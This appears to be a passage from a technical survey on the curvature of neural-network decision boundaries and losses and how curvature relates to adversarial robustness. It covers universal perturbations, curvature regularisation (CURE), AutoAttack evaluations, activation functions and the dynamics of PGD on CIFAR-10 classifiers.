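Suppose the true class lies inside a circle of radius 2, so that F = 4 − x₁² − x₂². At the boundary point (2, 0), the gradient is (−4, 0) and the Hessian is −2 times the identity matrix. Along the tangent direction (0, 1), the formula gives 2/4 = 0.5, which matches the circle's curvature of one over the radius. If the true class lies outside the circle, F changes sign and the formula gives −0.5.

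Curvature is therefore positive where the boundary bends around the image and negative where it bulges towards the image. Leaving out the minus sign in step 4 reverses these signs unless one also swaps the two logits.

At the boundary point nearest to the image, a distance D away, no principal curvature can exceed 1/D, as Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) also note in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. If the boundary bent round the image with a radius smaller than D, the points on either side would be closer to the image. Negative curvature has no such limit, so measurements at nearest boundary points may lean towards negative values simply because of how researchers choose the points.

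To measure curvature within a subspace, let the columns of a matrix W be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The eigenvalues of WᵀSW are the principal curvatures within the subspace, and they lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S. For a ten-dimensional subspace, computing WᵀSW takes only ten Hessian-vector products.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its decision boundary consists of flat facets that meet at creases, and exact second derivatives give zero curvature on every facet. Researchers therefore either take finite differences across the creases or train networks with smoother activation functions.

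### Mostly flat, with shared curved directions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images for two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN (*Classification regions of deep neural networks*, 2017; revised in 2018 as *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*). Most of the principal curvatures were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, and overall the values leaned negative.

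They then tested whether the boundary curves in the same directions for different images. They collected the most curved principal directions at 100 training images and extracted the directions these had most in common. They measured the boundary near 1,000 images not used in this calculation, and it was again much more curved in the leading shared directions than in random ones. These shared directions look like small patches of stripes when displayed as images.

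The first 200 shared directions span a subspace with 6.5% of the input dimensions. LeNet was much more robust to noise outside this subspace than to noise of the same length inside it. For adversarial perturbations made with DeepFool, the component inside the subspace was 0.64 times as long as the whole perturbation on LeNet and 0.60 times on NiN, compared with 0.25 for random noise. The subspace therefore contains 41% and 36% of the squared length of the adversarial perturbations, compared with about 6% for the noise. Adversarial perturbations lie disproportionately in the shared curved directions, although most of their squared length is outside them.

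This overlap must come from directions in which the boundary curves near other images, because an image's smallest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle and so has no component in the principal directions at that point. One plausible reason for the overlap is that the normal changes direction along a curved boundary. At (2, 0) on the circle, the boundary curves in the vertical direction, which is the normal a quarter of the way round.

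The 2017 version also used the tendency towards negative curvature to detect attacks. On LeNet, the mean principal curvature was negative for 97% of original images and positive for 96% of images that DeepFool had pushed just over the boundary. (These signs follow the paper's text and algorithm; the published table reverses them.) The sign changes because the perturbed image lies on the other side of nearly the same stretch of boundary. The detector became less accurate when Fawzi and colleagues made the perturbations larger, which an attacker could also do.

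### One perturbation for most images

A universal perturbation is a single change that makes a network mislabel most images. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) traces such perturbations to directions in which the boundary curves positively for many images at once.

Suppose an image is at distance 1 from the decision boundary and an attacker moves it at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary. The image never reaches the boundary if it is flat. If the boundary is a circle of radius R around the image's class, the image crosses it after a distance of √(2R − 1), which is 1.7 for R = 2 and 4.4 for R = 10. When the boundary curves this way along the same direction for many images, one step in that direction can push all of them across.

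The theorem extends this to a subspace of m dimensions. Every image is again at distance 1 from its boundary. Take the plane through an image that contains its shortest path to the boundary and one direction from the subspace. The theorem assumes that, for all but a share β of these directions, the region with the correct label in this plane lies inside a circle of radius 1/(2κ) that touches the boundary at the nearest point. There is then a single vector of length at most

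κ^(−1/2) + κ^(−1) · √(2 log(2/δ) / m)

that changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of all images. With circles of radius 2 (κ = 0.25), 50 dimensions and δ = 0.1, the bound is 3.4. Random noise has to be longer by a factor of the order of √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10.

The proof uses a random direction from the subspace. Such a direction is usually nearly perpendicular to an image's shortest path, as in the circle example, and the second term of the bound accounts for the deviation. Each image changes label with probability at least 1 − δ − β. The average share of mislabelled images over all directions is therefore at least 1 − δ − β, so at least one direction must mislabel at least that share.

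To test the prediction on LeNet, they projected the Hessians at 100 boundary points onto the tangent directions, averaged them, and took the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Random vectors from the span of these eigenvectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images, even though they were one fifth as long as the random noise needed to mislead the network on most images. An earlier algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from a subspace built from the normals did worse, which is evidence that curvature plays a role. Jetley, Lord and Torr later used averaged boundary Hessians to choose directions to delete from images.

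The experiment also explains why retraining on a few universal perturbations helps little. Random vectors from the subspace are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a network can learn to resist some and still be vulnerable to the rest. The subspaces for LeNet and NiN also overlap, which may be why universal perturbations often work on networks other than the one they were made for.

However, universal perturbations are small only compared with random noise. If noise has to be about 55 times as long as the smallest perturbation for an image, a universal perturbation one fifth as long as the noise is still about 11 times as long as the smallest one. The theorem assumes that the quadratic approximation holds over the full length of the universal perturbation, and measuring the Hessian at the nearest boundary point can't establish this.

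Another explanation is based on the network's internal features. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes an attack called FG-UAP, which exploits the fact that a network's activations for each class tend to gather around a common mean. A single perturbation can then cause the network to misclassify many images of the class. The two explanations are compatible, since similar activations could produce similar boundaries.

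### Which earlier formulas were wrong

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature fail on spheres of known radius. One formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis, uses the matrix I − ∇F∇Fᵀ without first scaling the gradient to length 1. On a circle of radius 2, it gives the correct curvature of 0.5 along the boundary, but 112.5 along the normal, where the curvature should be zero.

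The papers by Fawzi and colleagues print the same expression. If their code also used it, the normals at the 100 training images may have contributed to the shared curved directions. Adversarial perturbations would then overlap with those directions partly because of how the directions were calculated. The expression could equally be a misprint, since both papers describe P as a projection onto the tangent space. Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier calculations may have been correct.

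Paiton and colleagues object less convincingly to a formula by Poole and colleagues (2016). That formula does scale the gradient, and every error they report for it equals 1/(nR) for a sphere of radius R in n dimensions. This is the average error from counting the zero eigenvalue along the normal as a principal curvature. Without that eigenvalue, the formula is correct for all n − 1 tangent directions. Paiton and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the boundary locally as the graph of a function of n − 1 variables.

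They also say that the universal-perturbation study doesn't divide by ‖∇F‖. Without this division, the tangent directions at each image are still correct, but the average gives more weight to images where the logit difference is steep.

### Fifty perpendicular directions

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found more than 50 perpendicular adversarial directions for 30% of the test points on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. This count alone doesn't show that the boundary is close in 50 independent ways. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows that the loss can have a slope of at least α times the gradient's length along each of up to 1/α² perpendicular directions. Even for a two-class linear classifier, whose boundary has only one normal, 50 perpendicular directions can all reach the boundary within √50, or about 7.1, times the shortest distance.

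Paiton and colleagues used a stricter search. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, they used an optimiser to search for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on. The search kept pixel values within their valid range and found 50 directions for every image. They avoided clipping individual pixels, because clipping changes a perturbation's direction. When they tested the method from *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, no pair of vectors remained exactly perpendicular after clipping.

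A flat boundary would not produce 50 directions in such a search. If the first direction found is the normal, every direction perpendicular to it runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine boundaries around each class, so a perfect search would find at most nine directions. The optimiser is not perfect, and if the first direction missed the normal, later ones could still cross the boundary, but 50 directions are hard to explain without curved boundaries.

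Paiton and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained on adversarial examples with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Dividing their accuracy figures by each network's ordinary accuracy gives the number of images, out of 100, that change label within a given distance along a single direction:

| ℓ2 distance | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
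|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

On the standard network, an attacker barred from the nine closest directions could still change the label of 89 images within a distance of 0.25. The boundary is also close in directions that lie between the 50. For each subspace, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of these directions and found that the distance to the boundary grows smoothly as the subspace gains dimensions, mostly over the first few. They found similar trends in a larger network, WideResNet-70-16.

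The distances for random combinations are probably somewhat too low, because Paiton and colleagues left out samples that reached the boundary only outside the valid pixel range, and longer perturbations are more likely to leave that range. The excluded samples could be up to 60% of directions on the standard network and 40% on the adversarially trained one.

The results are also weaker on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For more than 95% of the images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Many MNIST pixels are already at or near pure black or white, which leaves an attacker less room to change them.

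### Curvature near the fifty directions

To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues trained versions of the two ResNet-50 networks with ELU activations, which replace the kink in ReLU with a smooth exponential curve below zero. They used 50 of the images and the ten closest directions for each, and published the results mostly as plots:

- Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures.
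- The boundary curved more within the subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than within random subspaces.
- Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The difference was smaller within random subspaces.
- On the standard network, the mean curvature near test images tended to be negative.

A random ten-dimensional subspace contains, on average, only 0.3% of the squared length of any given direction, so it will usually miss a few strongly curved ones. The larger curvature in the adversarial subspaces is therefore consistent with the finding of Fawzi and colleagues that the boundary is flat in most directions. The effect of adversarial training on boundary curvature is easier to interpret than its effect on the loss profiles, because a change in confidence can't flatten a boundary. But the measurements don't show that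 flattening the boundary causes the robustness, since the same training also moved the boundary further from the inputs.

### Are the dangerous directions few and isolated?

The negative mean curvature seems to conflict with the slow growth in distance. Where the boundary bulges towards an image, a step perpendicular to the shortest path moves the image further from the boundary. If the boundary were a sphere with the image outside, an attacker moving in a perpendicular direction would never reach it. Yet the search found dozens of perpendicular directions that lead to a boundary.

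These findings are compatible, because a mean over 3,071 principal curvatures can be negative even if the boundary bends round the image in several dozen directions, and the universal-perturbation argument requires only a subspace of positive curvature. Second derivatives at one point can't show whether the boundary turns back towards the image further out, or whether the boundary with a third class lies nearby. Paiton and colleagues found several wrong classes within the same subspace. The limit on positive curvature at the nearest point may account for part of the negative mean, though nobody appears to have measured how much.

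They conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated, and that sharp protrusions of the boundary do not cause them. The distances support this for the standard CIFAR-10 networks, where the directions that lead to adversarial examples form a connected region with at least several dozen dimensions. These directions may still be rare, since the search stopped at 50 to limit computation, and 50 is only 1.6% of the 3,072 available. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that attacks have difficulty succeeding, even with large budgets, when they can change only a small number of dimensions fixed in advance. An attacker who knows the network can choose the dimensions to suit each image, and changing a single one is then often enough to produce an adversarial example.

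## Testing whether lower curvature makes a network more robust

Adversarially trained networks have flatter losses and flatter decision boundaries than ordinary ones, but this doesn't show that flatness makes them robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether it does by working out how curvature limits the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and by training networks to have low curvature without showing them adversarial examples.

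### Bounds on the smallest successful perturbation

The analysis covers the two-class case and treats the loss as exactly quadratic around the image. Let c be the loss margin, the amount by which the loss must rise before the network misclassifies the image. For the cross-entropy loss, c = log 2 − ℓ(x). Let ν ≥ 0 be the largest eigenvalue of H, u a corresponding unit eigenvector, and r* the smallest perturbation, in ℓ2 norm, that raises the loss by c.

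A perturbation of length a can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖a through slope, when it points along the gradient, and by at most ½νa² through curvature, when it points along u. Even if one perturbation achieved both maximums, it could not cause an error until ‖g‖a + ½νa² reached c. The value of a at which the sum equals c is therefore a lower bound on the length of r*.

For an upper bound, suppose the attacker simply moves along u, with the sign that raises the loss. The rise is then |gᵀu|a + ½νa², and the attack succeeds when this reaches c. Solving the two quadratic equations for a gives

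(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = 1, c = 1 and gᵀu = 0.5, the bounds are:

| Largest eigenvalue ν | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The margin of 1 is only for illustration, since c can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, with two classes and cross-entropy. Both bounds fall as ν grows and approach √(2c/ν), which doesn't depend on the gradient. For the earlier two-coordinate example, the bounds are 0.210 and 0.214.

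Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a simplified version, with a lower bound of c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³ and an upper bound of c/|gᵀu|. The lower bound is useful only when curvature is small. In the example, it is −7 at ν = 4.

The main assumption is that the quadratic approximation holds all the way from the image to the misclassified input. If the loss curves more sharply further from the image, a misclassified input can lie closer than the lower bound. For a ReLU network, ν should be estimated from a finite difference whose step is about as long as the perturbation. Also, a higher ν implies lower bounds only if ‖g‖, gᵀu and c stay fixed, and training changes all of them.

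### How closely the gradient follows the most curved direction

The two bounds coincide when g and u are parallel. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average |gᵀu|/‖g‖ of 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards. For two random vectors in 3,072 dimensions, the value is typically about 0.02.

This alignment makes the bounds fairly tight. Without curvature, the upper bound is 2.3 times the lower bound at an alignment of 0.43 and 1.1 times at 0.90. At an alignment of 0.02, it would be 50 times the lower bound and practically useless. Alignment matters less when curvature is strong. With ν = 4 and the other values as in the table, the lower bound is 0.50, and the upper bound is 0.61 at an alignment of 0.43 and 0.52 at 0.90.

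But random vectors are a weak baseline. In a piecewise-linear network with two classes, the exact Hessian has only one curved direction, which is parallel to the gradient, so the alignment is 1 even before training. The measured 0.43 is lower, perhaps because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and a finite difference picks up curvature from the kinks between linear regions. A high alignment is therefore useful for the bounds but is little evidence of what a network has learned.

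### Training for low curvature directly

Curvature regularisation (CURE), the training method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built to test their explanation, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the image, take the sign of each entry and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction z.
2. Move a distance h along z and compute the gradient there.
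3. Take the squared length of the difference between the two gradients, ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖², which is approximately h²‖Hz‖².
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss plus γ times this penalty.

The sign of the gradient is a better choice for z than random directions because the gradient already points partly towards the most curved direction. Averaging ‖Hz‖² over random directions would penalise every eigenvalue, but most of those directions are nearly flat and each one requires computing another gradient. Using the gradient itself instead of its sign gave almost identical results.

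They started from ordinary trained networks and fine-tuned them for 20 passes over the data. They raised h from 0 to 1.5 during the first five passes, and set γ to 4 for ResNet-18 and 8 for WideResNet-28×10, a wider and deeper network. The penalty takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for adversarial training against a strong attack. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

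| Network | Training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Normal | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 36.3% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 43.7% | 79.4% |
| WideResNet | Normal | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| WideResNet | CURE | 41.4% | 83.1% |
| WideResNet | Adversarial | 45.8% | 87.3% |

CURE achieves most of the robustness of adversarial training, but both methods considerably reduce clean accuracy. On SVHN, against a ten-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% accuracy, compared with 0.9% for normal training and a published 33% for adversarial training.

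The adversarial-training figures come from Mądry and colleagues, who trained their own networks from scratch, so differences in architecture or training may explain some of the 7.4-percentage-point gap for ResNet-18. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest effects beyond the second order and poorly chosen values of γ and h as other explanations.

After CURE, the network's curvature profile closely resembled that of an adversarially fine-tuned network, and during fine-tuning robust accuracy rose as curvature fell. This is better evidence that lower curvature helps cause robustness than a comparison of finished networks, because the training objective contained no adversarial examples. The step size h is puzzlingly small. On the stated pixel scale, it changes each colour value by about one three-hundredth of the attack budget. If that scale is correct, the penalty must flatten the loss far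 beyond the short segment where it is applied.

### What stronger attacks changed

A network can resist PGD because its gradients are uninformative, even though small changes to the input would still make it misclassify. To check for this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran PGD for 40 and 100 steps on the WideResNet, which lowered its robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They also tried SPSA, which estimates slopes from changes in the loss instead of computing gradients. Accuracy under SPSA was 44.5%, so it was a weaker attack than PGD.

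Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on both CURE networks. Robust accuracy fell from 36.3% to 33.7% for the ResNet-18 and from 41.4% to 38.5% for the WideResNet. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues fell by about as much, from 47.0% to 44.0%. Croce and Hein report no AutoAttack result for the ResNet with the 43.7% figure.

These drops came from an APGD variant that targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn and uses a different loss. This loss compares differences between logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. APGD on the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 36.7% and 41.7%, slightly higher than the original PGD did, so climbing the same loss more effectively doesn't explain the drops.

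Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, left the two CURE networks with 43.5% and 47.7% accuracy. If CURE had merely hidden useful gradients, we would expect Square Attack to do better than the gradient-based attacks. It did do better on another defence in the same tests, leaving 20.4% accuracy where the APGD attacks left at least 32.3%. Several other defences lost more than 30 percentage points under AutoAttack. CURE's original figures were a little too high, but most of its robustness was real.

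### The case for slope

The bounds also shrink as the gradient grows, and the gradient alone may explain most of the vulnerability. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) start from the linear approximation, under which the worst perturbation within an ℓp budget ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖_q, where g is the gradient and 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an ℓ∞ budget, q is 1, so the relevant measure of slope is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

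Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using a gradient penalty, one-step adversarial examples or PGD examples, each at several strengths. When they plotted each network's vulnerability to PGD against its average gradient norm, the points lay almost on a single curve, regardless of the training method. Gradient penalties also gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as PGD training.

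However, the attacks in their main comparison could change each colour value by at most 0.5% of its range, or 1.3 shades, compared with 8 shades in the CURE tests. Raising the limit from 1.3 shades to 8 multiplies the slope's contribution by 6.3 and, in the quadratic approximation, the curvature's by 39. If curvature contributed a quarter as much as slope at 1.3 shades, it would contribute about 1.6 times as much as slope at 8. Vulnerability can therefore depend mostly on slope in their tests and largely on curvature at 8 shades.

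The effect of curvature is also hard to isolate because training can rarely reduce curvature without reducing slope, or the reverse. In the two-class piecewise-linear network, the loss gradient has length (1 − p)‖∇s‖ and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is p(1 − p)‖∇s‖², where s is the difference between the logits and p is the probability of the true class. Both contain ‖∇s‖, so a penalty on either one encourages the network to make s change less with the image. CURE may therefore work partly by reducing slope, and a gradient penalty partly by reducing curvature.

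In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) make the second suggestion about earlier work on gradient penalties. To separate curvature from slope, they divide the largest absolute eigenvalue of H by the length of the gradient plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example with ‖g‖ = 1 and ν = 4, this normalised curvature is about 4, and curvature can contribute as much as slope at a distance of 2/4 = 0.5. They point out that a network with low curvature can still have steep gradients, in which case it is not robust.

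Researchers have also trained networks with low normalised curvature, using layers with limited slopes and an activation function called centred softplus, (1/β) log((1 + e^(βx))/2). This function approaches the straight line x/2 as β approaches zero, and ReLU as β grows. A training penalty pushes β down. Without any adversarial training, these networks were more robust than standard ones and had similar accuracy. But limiting the slope of each layer also limits the slope of the whole network, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from lower curvature.

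Mustafa and colleagues came closer to separating the effects by comparing a penalty on the gradient of the logit difference with a penalty on both its gradient and its Hessian. For each network, they took the worse result of two PGD attacks, each with 50 steps and ten restarts. On MNIST, the two penalties and adversarial training gave similar results up to a budget of 4.0. Above that, the penalty with the Hessian term did better than the gradient-only penalty. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, the penalty with the Hessian term also beat the gradient-only penalty, but it did worse than adversarial training up to a budget of 4.0.

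The added Hessian term appears to help, at least on small greyscale images. Mustafa and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and even this comparison doesn't hold the slope fixed while changing the curvature. One obstacle to larger tests was the amount of computation required. In *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022) use a parallel version of the Lanczos algorithm to penalise the largest absolute eigenvalue more efficiently during training.

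### Activation functions with less curvature

Researchers can also change curvature through the activation function. For a network with one hidden layer and output w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), the input Hessian of the output is

W₁ᵀ diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁

where σ″ is the activation's second derivative and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If the weights stay the same, a smaller σ″ means less input curvature.

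Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks on PGD examples with different activations. Networks whose activations had higher curvature also had input Hessians with larger top eigenvalues. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images at a budget of 8/255, for the checkpoint that did best on separate validation images and for the final network. The last column shows the final network's gap in robust accuracy between training and test images. ReLU has a kink, and the four smooth functions are listed in order of decreasing curvature.

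| Activation | Best saved network | End of training | Training–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 51.1% | 49.3% | 33.2 points |
| LiSHT | 50.3% | 47.2% | 45.1 points |
| GELU | 50.2% | 49.3% | 16.1 points |
| Mish | 49.6% | 49.2% | 7.8 points |
| SiLU | 49.4% | 48.9% | 7.2 points |

Lower curvature greatly reduces overfitting to the training images, but the most robust network uses ReLU. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy at the end of training is 24.3% with SiLU and 18.8% with ReLU, though the best networks saved during training are almost equal, at 25.8% with SiLU and 25.9% with ReLU. Low-curvature activations mainly prevent robustness from declining late in training, which stopping early also does.

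*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that lowering curvature improves robustness only up to a point. The study uses activations whose maximum second derivative can be adjusted, such as x · sigmoid(αx), for which the maximum is α/2. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when this maximum was between 4 and 10, across two architectures, three methods of adversarial training and both CIFAR datasets.

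On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with a maximum of 7 reached 54.8%. ReLU reached 51.4%, and Swish (also called SiLU), with a maximum of 0.5, reached 48.1%. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance, but the decline on both sides of the optimum recurs across the experiments.

An activation's second derivative doesn't determine how curved the network can be. The function x · sigmoid(αx) equals 1/α times the same function with α = 1, applied to αx. If α is greater than 1, we can therefore replace the activation with the less curved α = 1 version without changing the function the network computes. This only requires multiplying the weights before the activation by α and dividing those after it by α. Changing α affects training, for example through the initial scale of the weights, but not which functions the network can represent. This is why Srinivas and colleagues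 limit the slopes of the other layers as well.

Measurements of the decision boundary also give reason not to use curvature as a robustness score. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) compared attacks that aim for one chosen wrong class with attacks that accept any wrong class. The second kind followed boundaries with lower estimated curvature, yet most of these attacks converged faster. An attacker with more classes to choose from has more chances of finding a nearby boundary, which may outweigh any difference in curvature.

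### A loss that is flat only at the image

A network can have a small gradient and a small Hessian at a clean image and still misclassify a nearby image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can hinder gradient-based attacks while leaving a network just as vulnerable. Their bounds can fail for the same reason.

Take again the linear classifier with an image 0.5 from the boundary and a logit difference of m times the distance. The gradient and the most curved direction are parallel, so the upper and lower bounds give the same prediction:

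| Multiplier m | Probability of the true class | Distance predicted by the bounds | True distance | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 1.34 | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 8.69 | 0.5 | 20 |

The prediction is almost right when the classifier is unsure, but more than 17 times too large at m = 20. There, the loss is almost flat at the image and rises sharply only near the boundary, so the second-order approximation doesn't capture the rise. Normalised curvature has the opposite problem because it increases with m, which makes the last classifier look the least robust even though all four make the same decisions.

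The theorem of Mustafa and colleagues avoids both errors. They use the difference f between two smooth logits, and let K_R be the largest norm of its Hessian anywhere within distance R of the image. Any perturbation δ that causes an error then satisfies

‖δ‖ ≥ max over R of min{ R, f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ½R·K_R) }

For the linear classifier, K_R is zero and the bound is exactly 0.5 in every row. In a deep network, finding the largest curvature in a neighbourhood takes a lot of computation, so the training penalty uses the Hessian only at the image and relies on curvature nearby being similar. As before, it can miss higher curvature nearby, although leaving out the softmax prevents confidence alone from causing this.

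The choice of images also matters, because a loss that looks flat on the training set may be steep on new images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, during training, average gradient norms fell on training images but rose on test images.

### Flat weights and uneven robustness

A flat loss over the weights can also make a network look safer than it is. The connection between weights and input is simplest in a linear layer, where changing the input x to x + δx has the same effect as changing the weights w to w + δw. In an October 2025 preprint, Walter and colleagues extend this idea to deep networks by splitting each network into a feature extractor and a final layer.

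In their analysis, if the loss is flat in the final layer's weights, it changes little within a ball around an image's features. The corresponding region of images is distorted because features can change faster along some input directions than others. If they change ten times as fast along one direction as along another, the region is roughly ten times narrower in the first. Robustness near an image can therefore vary greatly between input directions. Their numerical guarantee leaves out the slope of the loss because it assumes that the network is at a minimum, but their experiments don't depend on that guarantee.

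In one experiment, researchers multiplied the final layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50, which leaves all decisions unchanged apart from the effect of any bias terms. They tracked the loss over 25 steps of a weak ℓ2 PGD attack. With larger factors, the loss stayed nearly constant for longer and then rose abruptly. At a factor of 50, it barely changed before the rise, which began at different points for different images. Rescaling had flattened the loss around the images without moving misclassified inputs any further away.

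Under a stronger attack, with ten steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the measured sharpness of the loss peaked around the decision boundary, where the network is least certain. Beyond the boundary, the loss became almost flat again as the network grew confident in the wrong class. Measuring flatness only at the start or end of the attack would have missed the sharp region in between.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* relates the flatness of the loss in the weights to its curvature in the input, with the aim of stabilising attributions, which are maps of the pixels that influence a prediction. These maps often use input gradients, which change more slowly when curvature is low. The paper favours lowering curvature indirectly, through the dynamics of stochastic gradient descent or by replacing ReLU with a smoother function, because explicit penalties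 take much more computation. Stable attributions don't guarantee stable labels. For example, a linear classifier has the same logit gradient everywhere, but an attacker can still change its decision by following that gradient.

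## Why iterative attacks find steep and curved directions

PGD can find curved directions using only gradients, without computing the Hessian H. The gradient g at the original image depends only on slope, but once PGD has added a perturbation r, the gradient becomes roughly g + Hr. Every gradient after the first therefore includes the term Hr, which gives more weight to the most curved directions.

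### Gradient ascent on a quadratic loss

The simplest version of the attack has no budget and doesn't rescale the gradient. If the loss is exactly quadratic, each step adds α(g + Hr) to the perturbation r, which starts at zero. The Hessian multiplies the component of r along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the components never mix. If gᵢ and rᵢ are the components of g and r along eigenvector i, each step replaces rᵢ with (1 + αλᵢ)rᵢ + αgᵢ. After t steps, the displacement is

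rᵢ = gᵢ · ((1 + αλᵢ)ᵗ − 1) / λᵢ

or αtgᵢ if λᵢ is zero. It grows geometrically where the curvature is positive and linearly where it is zero.

With α = 0.05 and a slope of 0.2 along both axes, as in the two-coordinate example, the first step moves the image by 0.01 along each axis. After five steps, the displacement is 0.31 along the axis with λ = 20 and 0.05 along the flat axis. If an axis had λ = −20, the image would move 0.01 along it and stay there, because the slope at that point would be zero.

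An attack initially moves farther along steep directions than along curved ones. In a direction with no curvature but ten times the slope of the curved direction, the displacement after five steps is 0.5, compared with 0.31 in the curved direction. After six steps, the curved direction has the larger displacement, 0.63 compared with 0.60. A short attack therefore mostly follows slope, but curvature has more influence as the number of steps grows.

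If the slope along an eigenvector is exactly zero, the formula gives no displacement along it, however large the curvature. A random starting point avoids this because each step also multiplies the starting component by 1 + αλᵢ. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a random start typically has a component of about 0.018 along any given direction, and five steps that each double it would raise it to 0.58.

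Repeatedly multiplying by I + αH is power iteration on that matrix. With moderate steps, gradient ascent favours the most positive eigenvalue of H, whereas power iteration on H finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value. Favouring positive curvature helps the attacker, because moving along a direction of negative curvature eventually lowers the loss.

### Where the growth formula fails

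A perturbation budget stops this growth early. In the two-coordinate example, the perturbation would exceed an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 on the fifth step.

The Hessian also changes as the image moves. For example, in a two-class linear classifier whose logit difference is ten times the distance to the boundary, the loss at an image 0.5 from the boundary has a largest second derivative of 0.66. This rises to 25 at the boundary and falls back to 0.66 at the same distance on the other side. With α = 0.05, the growth formula predicts that gradient ascent will reach the boundary after 55 steps, but it takes only 33. Beyond the boundary, the formula eventually overestimates the displacement, because the gradient's length never exceeds 10 and the displacement's growth becomes close to linear.

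For a ReLU network, the eigenvalues in the formula should again come from finite differences, here over a distance comparable to the attack's steps.

### ℓ2 steps of fixed length

PGD with an ℓ2 budget rescales each gradient to a fixed length, so the attack doesn't slow down when a confident network has a small gradient. In the linear classifier above, the attack reaches the boundary in ten steps of 0.05, whatever the confidence. The displacement can no longer grow geometrically, but the steps still turn towards the curved direction.

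The table shows five such steps in the two-coordinate example. The shares are fractions of squared length, and the cosine is between the gradients before and after each step.

| Step | Curved axis's share of the step | Its share of the whole perturbation | Cosine | Total rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 95% | 77% | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 99% | 87% | 1.00 | 0.22 |
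| 4 | 99.5% | 92% | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 94% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Recomputing the gradient once turns the attack's next step almost completely. The total perturbation turns more slowly because it still includes the diagonal first step. The loss passes the error threshold of 0.5 on the fifth step.

### ℓ∞ steps and the sign pattern

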